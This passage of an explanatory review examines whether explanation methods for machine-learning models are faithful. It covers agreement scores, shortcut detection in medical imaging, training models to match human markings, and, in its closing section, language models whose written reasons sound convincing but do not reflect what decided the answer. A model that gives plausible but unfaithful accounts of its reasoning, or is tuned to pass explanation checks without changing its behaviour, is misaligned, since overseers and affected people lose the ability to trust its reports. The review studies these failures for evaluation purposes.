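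Splitting a joint effect between two factors can also hide a useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and credit applications. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named reason. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

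Before choosing a test, a team should decide what it will use the explanation to claim. If a notice is meant to tell applicants what to correct, the test should change one factor at a time. If a radiologist will read a heat map as showing everything the model needed, the test should keep only the highlighted area of the image.

### Equally accurate models can have different explanations

Two models can make the same predictions by relying on different inputs. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti showing that explanation methods can closely match a model's predictions and still overlook relevant inputs or give them the wrong weight.

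*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often complete models differ in this way. The study trained four tree-based models and one logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies were similar, from 79% to 83%. The study then compared the models' SHAP rankings only on cases where all five made the same prediction, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

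The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35% of comparisons fell below 0.5. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 77% of comparisons differed in at least one of the top three inputs.

Interactions between inputs can produce this result. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the combination. A logistic regression gives each input its own fixed weight and may spread the effect over related inputs. Both models can still put most people in the right income group.

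The differences affect inputs that matter to the people concerned. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated high risk, the tree-based model relied most on prior convictions (38% of the importance), while the logistic regression relied most on age (42%). On census data, the tree-based model relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression, even though the two models gave the same answers.

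The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The study used one version of SHAP for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to both kinds of model on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In a separate experiment, tree-based models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000. But the default settings probably produced the same model each time, so this result doesn't rule out differences due to training.

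Even a modest gap is a problem for agreement scores, because a single reference ranking cannot match two models that rank the inputs differently. If experts put prior convictions first, the tree-based model scores higher than the logistic regression, although both make the same predictions and both explanations may be faithful. A court might reasonably prefer the model that relies on convictions rather than age, but that preference would be a judgement about which grounds are acceptable.

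### When agreement and faithfulness rise together

The strongest evidence in favour of agreement scores comes from the study by Oliva and Lago-Fernández, who found that explanations with better removal scores also agreed more closely with people. Their measure, the Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC), compares two ways of removing inputs. For each percentage k:

EPC = (k/100) × (accuracy without the lowest-ranked k% − accuracy without all the rest) / original accuracy

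Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and its accuracy drops to 81% when the lower-ranked half of the inputs is removed and to 27% when the upper half is removed. The EPC at k = 50 is 0.5 × (81 − 27)/90 = 0.30, against an ideal of 0.50. The EPC score summarises the whole curve relative to the ideal, so it would be 0.60 if the EPC were 60% of the ideal at every k.

They first applied the score to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For the human judgments, they used a published list of words that people had rated from −5 to +5 for sentiment. They counted how often each word appeared among an explanation's five highest-ranked or five lowest-ranked words, and correlated those counts with the ratings.

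| Explanation method | EPC score | Correlation with human word ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The two orders are the same. A fourth method in the study was mathematically identical to input × gradient here, so it adds no evidence. Three methods would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the correlations are close together, so this is a weak test by itself.

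An explanation's faithfulness to the model can diverge from its agreement with the word list. For example, Integrated Gradients ranked "7" among the top five words every time it appeared, probably because reviewers give ratings such as 7 out of 10. The word list gives "7" no sentiment value. If the model did rely on "7", a faithful explanation would rank it highly and therefore agree less with the list.

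The image test applied five explanation methods to 100 photographs. People had drawn a box around the main object in each one, and the researchers measured how much of each explanation's top 1% of pixels lay inside the box. They removed pixels by blurring them.

| Explanation method | EPC score | Share of the top 1% inside the human box |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 78% |
| One-step Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 79% |
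| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.47 | 71% |
| Input × gradient | 0.41 | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 65% |

The five methods rank in the same order on EPC score and on agreement with the human boxes, except that the top two are swapped, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. But this result depends on blurring. With uniform replacement, Grad-CAM had the best EPC score despite having the lowest agreement with the human boxes.

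Blurring may also have favoured the two versions of Integrated Gradients, which compare each picture with a reference image. The one-step version is identical to input × gradient when the reference is all zeros, but the two methods have different scores in the table. The reference was therefore probably the blurred picture, which would mean that the test took its replacement pixels from the same image.

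Oliva and Lago-Fernández chose individual photographs in which Grad-CAM's explanation agrees well with people but is unfaithful to the model, or the reverse. In a picture of a building at sunset, 91% of Grad-CAM's top pixels lay inside the human box, but they showed orange sky. The model's confidence in the correct answer was 4% when it was given only those pixels. In a picture of a parachutist, none of the top pixels lay inside the box. They showed blue sky, which was a real shortcut for the model, since its confidence in "parachute" was 96% when it was given only those pixels.

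Despite these exceptions, the overall pattern makes sense. People recognise an object in a photograph by looking at the object, and an accurate classifier trained on varied pictures often relies on the object too. When it does, a more faithful explanation will highlight more of the object and agree more closely with people. The same should hold for film reviews, where both readers and models rely on words such as "excellent".

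Agreement and faithfulness should therefore rise together when the model relies on mostly the same inputs as people and the reference ranking includes those inputs. They should diverge when the model uses a shortcut, when it has found a valid signal that experts don't know, or when several inputs carry the same information. A team can use agreement to choose between explanation methods only after establishing that the model relies on the expected inputs, which is often what the team hoped the agreement score would prove.

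If the invented lender swapped the coefficients of postcode and missed payments, the experts' order would be correct and a faithful explanation would score +1, the same as the false explanation of the original formula. Someone can tell the two cases apart only by setting missed payments to 0 and checking whether the risk falls by 4 points or by half a point.

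## Testing whether agreement exposes a faulty model

An agreement score works as a safety check only if it falls when something is wrong. A generally sound model can get one case wrong, and a model can rely on a shortcut yet still get most test cases right. Medical imaging offers the most evidence on both faults because radiologists have marked where disease appears on thousands of images, and researchers can compare those marks with models' heat maps.

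### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

The best-known comparison is the CheXlocalize benchmark, from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others outlined them again to show how closely radiologists match each other. All seven heat-map methods tested matched the first set of outlines less closely than the second group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the outlines was about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. Some of the gap may come from the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps rather than from the network.

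Accurate diagnosis did not always come with accurate localisation. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, yet the peak of the heat map fell on the device only about a third of the time. Overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, but the relationship was weak.

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report much closer agreement. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer design, to tell healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones and healthy mammograms from cancerous ones.

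| Network | Accuracy | Abnormal cases detected | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, chest X-rays | 70.4% | 78.6% | 88.1% |
| Transformer, chest X-rays | 77.4% | 61.3% | 94.7% |
| Convolutional, mammograms | 90.3% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Transformer, mammograms | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

These percentages are high mainly because the formula counts all matching pixels, including those that neither the heat map nor the radiologists marked. The accuracy figures imply that about a third of the chest X-rays in the test set were abnormal, so the radiologists had nothing to mark on the other two thirds. A blank heat map would score 100% on those. If the radiologists' boxes covered 10% of each abnormal image on average, the blank map would score 90% on those images and 96.7% overall, which is higher than either network's score.

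The table also gives little reason to treat agreement as a sign of safety. On chest X-rays, the transformer agreed more closely with the radiologists but missed 39% of the abnormal cases, while the convolutional network missed 21%. Zhu and colleagues also used a different explanation method for each model, so the difference in agreement may come from the methods rather than the models.

### Scores for right and wrong predictions

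Agreement can warn of a mistake only if it is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and a transformer trained on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They ran both models on new patients from the same hospital, patients from Stanford, and patients from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

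They measured plausibility as the share of the heat map inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest takes up. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat map, the score is 1.6. They then took pairs of positive calls, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher score. If the score carried no information about which call was right, this would happen in half the pairs (0.5). The table shows the results for the convolutional network.

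| Test patients from | Heat map inside the chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, the heat-map score stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites, and confidence was again the better predictor of whether a call was correct. The heat maps for wrong calls usually looked as reasonable as those for correct calls.

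The heat maps carried some information in Hanoi, but it was hard to use. After the researchers accounted for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among wrong calls at the training hospital, but more common among right calls in Hanoi. An error detector tuned at the training hospital therefore got worse in Hanoi when it included the heat-map score. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two hospitals had different mixes of findings, since the relation between heat-map score and correctness was close to chance within single findings at both. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive calls in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps cut it to 50%.

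Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital may be correct calls, because software extracted the labels there from written reports, whereas the Stanford and Hanoi labels came from radiologists' consensus. The bigger limitation is that requiring a heat map's peak to fall inside the chest is a much weaker test than requiring it to fall inside a radiologist's outline. By the stricter test, agreement had some value for one network. At Stanford, the peak of the convolutional network's heat map fell inside the outline for 69% of the findings it detected, compared with 54% of all outlined findings, including those it missed. The transformer showed the reverse pattern, with 15% for the findings it detected and 37% for all outlined findings.

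Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used boxes drawn by radiologists to examine the mistakes of three networks. They made 1,528 heat maps with Integrated Gradients. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still concentrated on real abnormal areas more than chance would predict. When one of the networks missed a finding, its map still highlighted that finding about half the time. Even on correct predictions, no more than about 15% of any network's heat map fell inside the boxes on average. A reviewer would therefore have seen sensible-looking maps on many wrong predictions and low overlap on many correct ones.

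### What the network read inside the region

A heat map shows a location, but several different features can share that location. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) give the example of a network that grades brain tumours. The map highlights a region, and the network predicts a high-grade tumour. A neurosurgeon who finds this convincing has filled in the reasoning that the region takes up contrast dye and that such uptake indicates a high grade. The network may instead have used the region's size, its texture or a scanning artefact there, and the heat map would look the same.

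Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes networks that used the drain as a sign of the disease. A coarse heat map over the affected side of the chest would satisfy a radiologist whether the network had detected the collapsed lung or the drain. But a network that relies on the drain could miss the disease in untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

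Other shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) reports that some mammography models learned image characteristics specific to one manufacturer's machines and did worse on other equipment. If such characteristics run through the whole image, they are also present in the tumour, so outlining the tumour cannot separate the two.

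Researchers can test which parts of an image a network uses by changing the image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs and tested whether networks could still classify them. They also asked a radiology resident to read the masked X-rays. A network that still does well on images a person can no longer classify is probably using a shortcut. This test can miss a shortcut that lies under the mask, such as a chest drain, so *RoentMod* (2025) edits the X-ray itself instead.

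### Shortcuts that heat maps revealed and missed

Heat maps have exposed real shortcuts that were visible and lay away from the disease. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a network that correctly detected pneumonia in the lower right lung. Its heat map gave that area little or even negative weight and placed the strongest evidence for pneumonia at the lower edges of the image. The framing may have identified the scanner, and some scanners are used on more pneumonia patients than others. This map would rightly have scored very low on agreement with a radiologist's outline of the lung.

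The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes similar cases, in which radiologists used heat maps to find models that relied on arrows, image borders and the letters marking left and right. Because these are all reported successes, they do not show how often heat maps miss a shortcut. Measuring that requires models whose faults are known in advance.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models. One estimated the stage of bone development from X-rays of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. They confirmed this by checking that adding the tag to other images changed the model's answer to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases. They also built models that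 relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and sound models that hardly reacted to any of these three signals.

On images with the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps for a sound model, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged images. An engineer who saw those maps could reject a good model. None of the methods revealed the blurred background, and none reliably revealed the tag or the stripes when the test images did not contain them.

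The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the faulty classifier, the median answer on a five-point scale was 4 without explanations, 3 with heat maps, and still 3 when the researchers also warned people about possible shortcuts. People rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, only when they had both the warning and a different type of explanation, which tests for a named concept such as "tag".

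### The case for agreement

An agreement score has an advantage over the people in that experiment because nobody has to guess the shortcut. Experts only have to mark the part of each image that should matter, and the score falls if the model relies on a tag, a border or anything else outside it. A computer can also calculate the score for thousands of images, so an occasional misleading heat map matters less.

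*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, shows how well agreement can expose a faulty model. It builds on *Shared Interest*, which sorts individual images by how well the explanation matches the human marking, and extends that method to an average for a whole model. In one test, two networks were trained to read handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour gave away the digit in the faulty network's training images but was random in the sound network's.

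In another test, two networks judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The faulty one was trained on photographs in which smiling people had black hair far more often than blond hair. For both tasks, the researchers measured how often the explanation's most important point fell on the digit or the mouth.

| Network | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy after removing it | Most important point in the human region |
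|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sound | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, faulty | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, sound | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, faulty | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% |

A developer who had only the original test data would have chosen the faulty network both times, because it was slightly more accurate. The agreement score was clearly better for the other network, and a developer could have used it without suspecting the square or the hair. This is the best evidence that agreement can improve safety, and it supports using the score to compare models trained for the same task.

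Turning the score into a pass mark is harder. The sound smile network's most important point fell on the mouth only 26.3% of the time, and a developer without the faulty network for comparison might have rejected it. Bang and colleagues also trained three smile networks on balanced data, all 92% or 93% accurate. The most important point fell on the mouth 84% of the time for the first, 39% for the second and 0.2% for the third, which mostly used the nose. If the reference were the mouth alone, the third network would look as bad as the one that used hair colour, even though cheeks and noses also move when people smile.

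Both planted shortcuts lay outside the human region, where shortcuts are easiest to catch. Bang and colleagues examined 195 networks that classify everyday photographs and found accurate ones with low agreement and inaccurate ones with high agreement. They suggest that some shortcuts lie within the object, as when a network recognises apples only by their red colour. The scores also depended on the explanation method. Average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another, so a comparison is fair only if every model uses the same method. Using the same method is still not enough when the models differ in design, because one of the methods produced blocky maps for transformers, which lowered their scores.

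Agreement has a similar role in two medical studies. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three lung-cancer models that gave nearly identical outputs but quite different explanations, and found that in failure cases the models tended to focus outside the lung. It recommends formally checking heat maps against anatomical boundaries and ruling out any model that fails, however accurate it is. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) found a skin-cancer model that relied on the dark corners of photographs. It concludes only that a heat map clearly highlighting areas away from the lesion could flag a prediction to ignore, and that a map highlighting the lesion does not justify trusting a prediction. The false alarms that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found are a reason to investigate a failed check before rejecting the model.

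### Why experts caught the asthma rule

The rule from the first section that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk is probably the best-known example of a fault that experts caught and accuracy scores did not reveal. Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015, but it came from an earlier project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, and doctors noticed the one about asthma. A system that followed it might have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had kept them alive. A neural network was more accurate, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern or others that nobody could see.

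The model's predictions fitted the historical records, so more testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. The doctors exposed it by applying their own knowledge to the model's actual rule, which showed how asthma affected the prediction. They did not rely on a separate explanation method or reduce their judgement to a score. The case is good evidence for letting experts inspect a model whose workings they can read, but much weaker evidence for comparing feature rankings, since a ranking would have shown only that asthma mattered.

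### Plausibility that follows correctness

In an earlier version of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues accept that people will judge explanations by whether they make sense, but argue that developers should not try to make every explanation score highly on this. They reason that when people explain things to each other, listeners generally assume that a sensible explanation comes with a sound conclusion and treat a poor explanation as a reason for doubt. An explanation that looks equally sensible when the model is wrong makes that assumption unreliable. Users who don't notice will accept the model's mistakes, and those who do may stop trusting its good predictions as well.

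They therefore want researchers to measure how closely plausibility follows correctness. This measurement can reverse a choice between two explanation methods. Suppose a model makes 80 correct predictions and 20 wrong ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanations of correct predictions | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Plausible explanations of wrong predictions | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
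| Plausible explanations overall | 95% | 76% |
| Share of implausible explanations that mark a mistake | 1 of 5 | 16 of 24 |

Method A has higher average agreement, but a doctor who double-checked every prediction with an implausible explanation would catch one mistake with method A and 16 with method B.

No explanation method can guarantee this pattern by itself. If a network bases a wrong prediction on the right part of the lung, a faithful heat map will look plausible. To make it look implausible, the method would have to misrepresent what the network used or somehow detect that the prediction was wrong, in which case it would be simpler to show the doctor a warning. Plausibility can follow correctness only to the extent that the model's mistakes come from using the wrong inputs, and the results from Chapagai and colleagues suggest that many do not. An unexpected but valid signal also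 weakens the link, because it makes a correct prediction look implausible.

Still, the argument against maximising agreement holds even if no one reaches the ideal. Jin and colleagues offer no experiments, but researchers can easily test their proposal by reporting agreement separately for right and wrong predictions.

### How much a pass or a failure should change the estimate

The same reasoning applies to whole models. How much a test result says about a hidden shortcut depends on how often faulty and sound models pass. Suppose that 20% of the models submitted for approval rely on a shortcut, that 60% of those pass an agreement test, and that 90% of sound models pass. These rates are invented. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

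| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on a shortcut | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 models that pass, 120 rely on a shortcut, as do 80 of the 160 that fail. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to 14%. A failure raises it to 50%, which still leaves an even chance that the model is sound.

Failing the test multiplies the odds that a model relies on a shortcut by 40/10 = 4, because faulty models fail four times as often as sound ones. Passing multiplies those odds by 60/90, or about 0.67. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two rates at a time.

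| Situation | Models with a shortcut | Of these, pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a shortcut after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| Shortcuts lie outside the marked region | 20% | 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |
| Shortcuts mostly lie inside it | 20% | 85% | 90% | 19% | 27% |
| Reference leaves out many valid inputs | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
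| Shortcuts are rare | 5% | 60% | 90% | 3% | 17% |
| Shortcuts are common | 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Faulty models look more plausible than sound ones | 20% | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |

The second row resembles the experiments with the coloured square and hair colour, where a pass is reassuring. The third is closer to the chest drain example, where a pass barely changes the probability that the model is faulty. In the fourth, sound models fail as often as faulty ones, so the result is not evidence either way. In the last row, a pass slightly raises the probability of a fault.

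A developer can estimate the pass rates by training some sound models and some with planted shortcuts, then running the agreement test on all of them. Some of the planted shortcuts should lie inside the region experts would mark, or the test will look better than it is. The share of models that rely on a shortcut in practice is harder to estimate, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a low and a high figure.

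Repeating the same test on more images adds little, because a network that passed because the drain lies over the lung will pass again for the same reason. The chance of a shortcut therefore stays close to 14%, whereas two independent passes would lower it from 20% to 10%. A different kind of test can add more. Suppose the 840 models that passed are then given an image-editing test, which 20% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones pass. That leaves 24 faulty models and 648 sound ones, so the chance of a shortcut falls to about 4%.

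## Finding out whether the system was trained to agree

An assessor learns less from an agreement score once a developer has tuned the model to raise it. In the previous section's invented example, 120 of the 840 models that passed relied on a shortcut, so a pass lowered the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 14%.

Suppose developers use experts' markings to tune the 160 models that failed, half of which relied on a shortcut. If three quarters of each half pass on the second attempt, 60 faulty models and 60 sound ones join those that had already passed. If the tuning changed only the explanations, 180 of the 960 passing models rely on a shortcut, or 19%, and a pass is almost no evidence that a model is sound. If it also stopped the 60 faulty models from relying on the shortcut, only 120 of the 960 do, or 12.5%, and the tuning made the models safer. The agreement scores could be identical in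 both cases, so the assessor has to find out what else changed when agreement rose.

### Training with a penalty for looking elsewhere

Developers can train a model on human markings by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, give the formula for the best-known version, "right for the right reasons", which dates from 2017. Without a term that keeps the model's weights small, it is:

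loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared gradients for the inputs that people marked as irrelevant)

The gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The developer chooses λ, the penalty's weight. In the invented lender's formula, postcode has a coefficient of 4, so its gradient is 4. If experts mark postcode as irrelevant and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. Cutting the coefficient to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.1. In a formula this simple, lowering the penalty makes the model rely less on postcode.

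A neural network can avoid the penalty while still using the input. Suppose it adds 4 points to the risk score only when an applicant's postcode value is above 0.5. For an applicant with a value of 1, a slight change in postcode has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both 0. A gradient-based explanation would leave postcode out, even though setting it to 0 would lower the score by 4 points.

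Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find near each training case, which would detect the lender's step if the search reached 0.5. Their method made about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods, and it worked with markings on only a fifth of the training examples.

For images, *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty, multiplied by λ, to the loss. The penalty is the average heat-map value outside the human outline minus the average value inside it. On breast ultrasound scans, the overlap between heat map and outline was 34% to 43% for the six networks they trained this way, and no more than 3% for networks guided by regions that another AI model had picked out. Performance on new images improved or stayed about the same. They also found that the highlighted regions influenced the networks' decisions more than with recent methods, so the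 training seems to have changed more than the heat maps.

Gains in agreement are often much larger than gains in accuracy. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) reports better localisation after similar training, but describes its modest gain in classification as a favourable trend rather than a definite improvement.

### Whether the penalty helps on new data

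In *SIM-ECG* (KC, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), doctors highlighted the important stretches of 1,359 of the 17,441 training recordings. For those recordings only, a penalty suppressed the network's gradients outside the highlighted stretches. The network scored higher on test recordings than one trained without the markings, and in a blind comparison the medical team always preferred its heat maps. But the test recordings came from the same collection as the training ones, so the study doesn't show that the network would do better at another hospital. The team's preference is weaker evidence than the test scores, because the heat maps displayed the same kind of gradient that the penalty had suppressed.

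Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, tested networks on X-rays from outside the original hospital. They recorded where eight radiologists and trainees looked on 80 chest X-rays and blacked out the areas each reader had not viewed. They pre-trained seven networks on these images, then tested the networks on complete X-rays. With all eight readers' gaze, the networks' score for separating abnormal from normal X-rays rose from 0.69 to 0.73 on one outside collection and from 0.67 to 0.68 on another, though the smaller rise could be chance. With one reader's gaze, the score fell slightly on the second collection. The reader whose gaze helped most on the original hospital's images ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

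Even the gain on the first collection may not come from the gaze data, because the gaze-trained networks had first updated every layer, while the comparison networks updated only their final layers. Training a third group on X-rays with randomly chosen areas blacked out would have shown how much the radiologists' attention contributed.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a control of this kind on models that answer questions about pictures. One method they tested trained a model to agree with people by penalising it for ranking image regions differently. It raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. When the researchers reversed the human importance scores, so that the model learned to favour the regions people ignored, accuracy was 48.0%. With random scores it was 48.1%.

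This probably happened because the common answers differed between the training and test questions. Any penalty that stopped the model from memorising common answers helped, regardless of which regions it pointed to. On a dataset where the common answers stayed the same, training on the human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that experiments in this field hide the benefit of good markings. Many questions concern objects that the model's image features fail to capture, and a common way of matching markings to objects labels 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only about 2.6 are. Cleaner markings might therefore beat random ones, but a developer who credits human guidance for an improvement still needs to show that random markings don't produce the same improvement.

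### Better agreement without better performance

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) directly tests whether agreement and performance improve together. Its two chest X-ray tasks each had a planted shortcut. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection, while most of those in the test set came from the other. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The table compares a network trained without human markings with three that used them. Overlap is the intersection over union between the gradient map and the human marking.

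| Training | Heart: separation | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: separation | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markings | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled pixels outside the marking | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalty if scrambling changes the network's internal response | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for gradients outside the marking | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

All three methods improved performance on both tasks, which is good evidence that markings can weaken a shortcut. But agreement was a poor guide to which method had worked. On pneumonia, the network with the highest overlap separated patients no better than guessing, and the best-performing network had slightly lower overlap than the one trained without markings. When the researchers removed the link between hospital and disease from the heart task, the gradient penalty still raised overlap from 0.48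 to 0.55, but it raised separation only from 0.93 to 0.94. The samples were small and the planted shortcuts unusually strong, so the mismatch between overlap and performance may be smaller in practice.

The penalty can also do harm if the experts' list is incomplete. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses penalties on every input outside a list of known causes. Such a penalty applies both to shortcuts and to any valid causes that the experts left out.

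Suppose an unlisted cause and a shortcut carry identical information, and the model needs their coefficients to add up to 2. A penalty on the coefficients' absolute size is the same whether the cause or the shortcut gets the full coefficient, so training may keep only the shortcut. A penalty on their squared size is 4 if one input gets the full coefficient and 2 if each gets a coefficient of 1, so the shortcut gets half the weight. Either way, the model could fail when the shortcut disappears, even though it was trained to respect expert knowledge.

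### Tuning the explanation in either direction

The clearest demonstration that agreement can move independently of accuracy comes from Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They took a network that classifies chest X-rays and continued its training on 668 images with radiologists' outlines, from the CheXlocalize benchmark. To the usual prediction error they added the average squared difference between the heat map and the outline:

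loss = prediction error + α × (heat map − outline)²

Minimising this pulls the heat map towards the outline. In a second version, they swapped the inside and outside of the outline, which pushed the map away from the disease. They then tested the networks on 234 other images.

| Further training | Partly collapsed lung: separation | Peak of map inside outline | Widened central chest: separation | Peak of map inside outline |
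|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 11% | 0.83 | 36% |
| Towards the outline | 0.84 | 58% | 0.87 | 93% |
| Away from the outline | 0.83 | 3% | 0.87 | 0% |

For the widened chest, the network trained to point away from the finding (third row) improved by the same amount as the one trained to match radiologists. This rules out matching radiologists as the cause of the improvement, and the extra images are a more likely cause. A developer who showed only the first two rows could claim that matching radiologists had improved diagnosis.

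The main experiments covered three network designs and four explanation methods, each with and without earlier training on radiology images. For each combination, the researchers took as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contained and measured what share fell inside it. They did this for the version tuned towards the outline and the version tuned away from it, then subtracted the second share from the first. The largest gap was 0.243, for a transformer explained with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The two versions of that network had almost the same separation, 0.724 and 0.723.

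Most combinations were harder to move, with a gap below 0.05 in 13 of the 23 that gave a result. Some of these small gaps reflect tuning that worked badly, especially with layer-wise relevance propagation, so they do not prove that the explanation resists manipulation. In other cases the tuning damaged the network, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Each network was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

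Baniecki and colleagues conclude that an agreement score describes the combination of model and explanation method. The score cannot show whether the tuning led the network to use new evidence or only changed its explanation map. Removing the highlighted region and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish the two.

People can also deceive explanation methods deliberately. Ghitu and colleagues note that an imperceptible change to an input can transform a gradient-based explanation without changing the prediction. Rawal and colleagues' 2025 tests of disguised lending and justice models show that checks on explanations can be deceived too.

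### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and developers train them partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that this training, together with the vast amount of human writing the models learn from, makes their explanations convincing without making them faithful.

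Raters see the text but not the computation behind the answer, so they can only judge whether the reasons make sense to them. Their approval is therefore another measure of agreement, and the model may have been trained to increase it.

Suppose a lender's language model rejects an application, and its written explanation is that the applicant's debt was too high. An underwriter may find that reason sensible. The lender can test it by lowering the debt and changing nothing else. If the model still rejects the application, but accepts the original with a different postcode, the written reason was misleading.

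Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a question about whether a sentence describing a footballer's throw-in is plausible. The model chose option B, "plausible", because throw-ins are common in football. After the researchers swapped the two labels, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but neither mentions the order of the options, which appears to have decided the answer. Other tests cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning.

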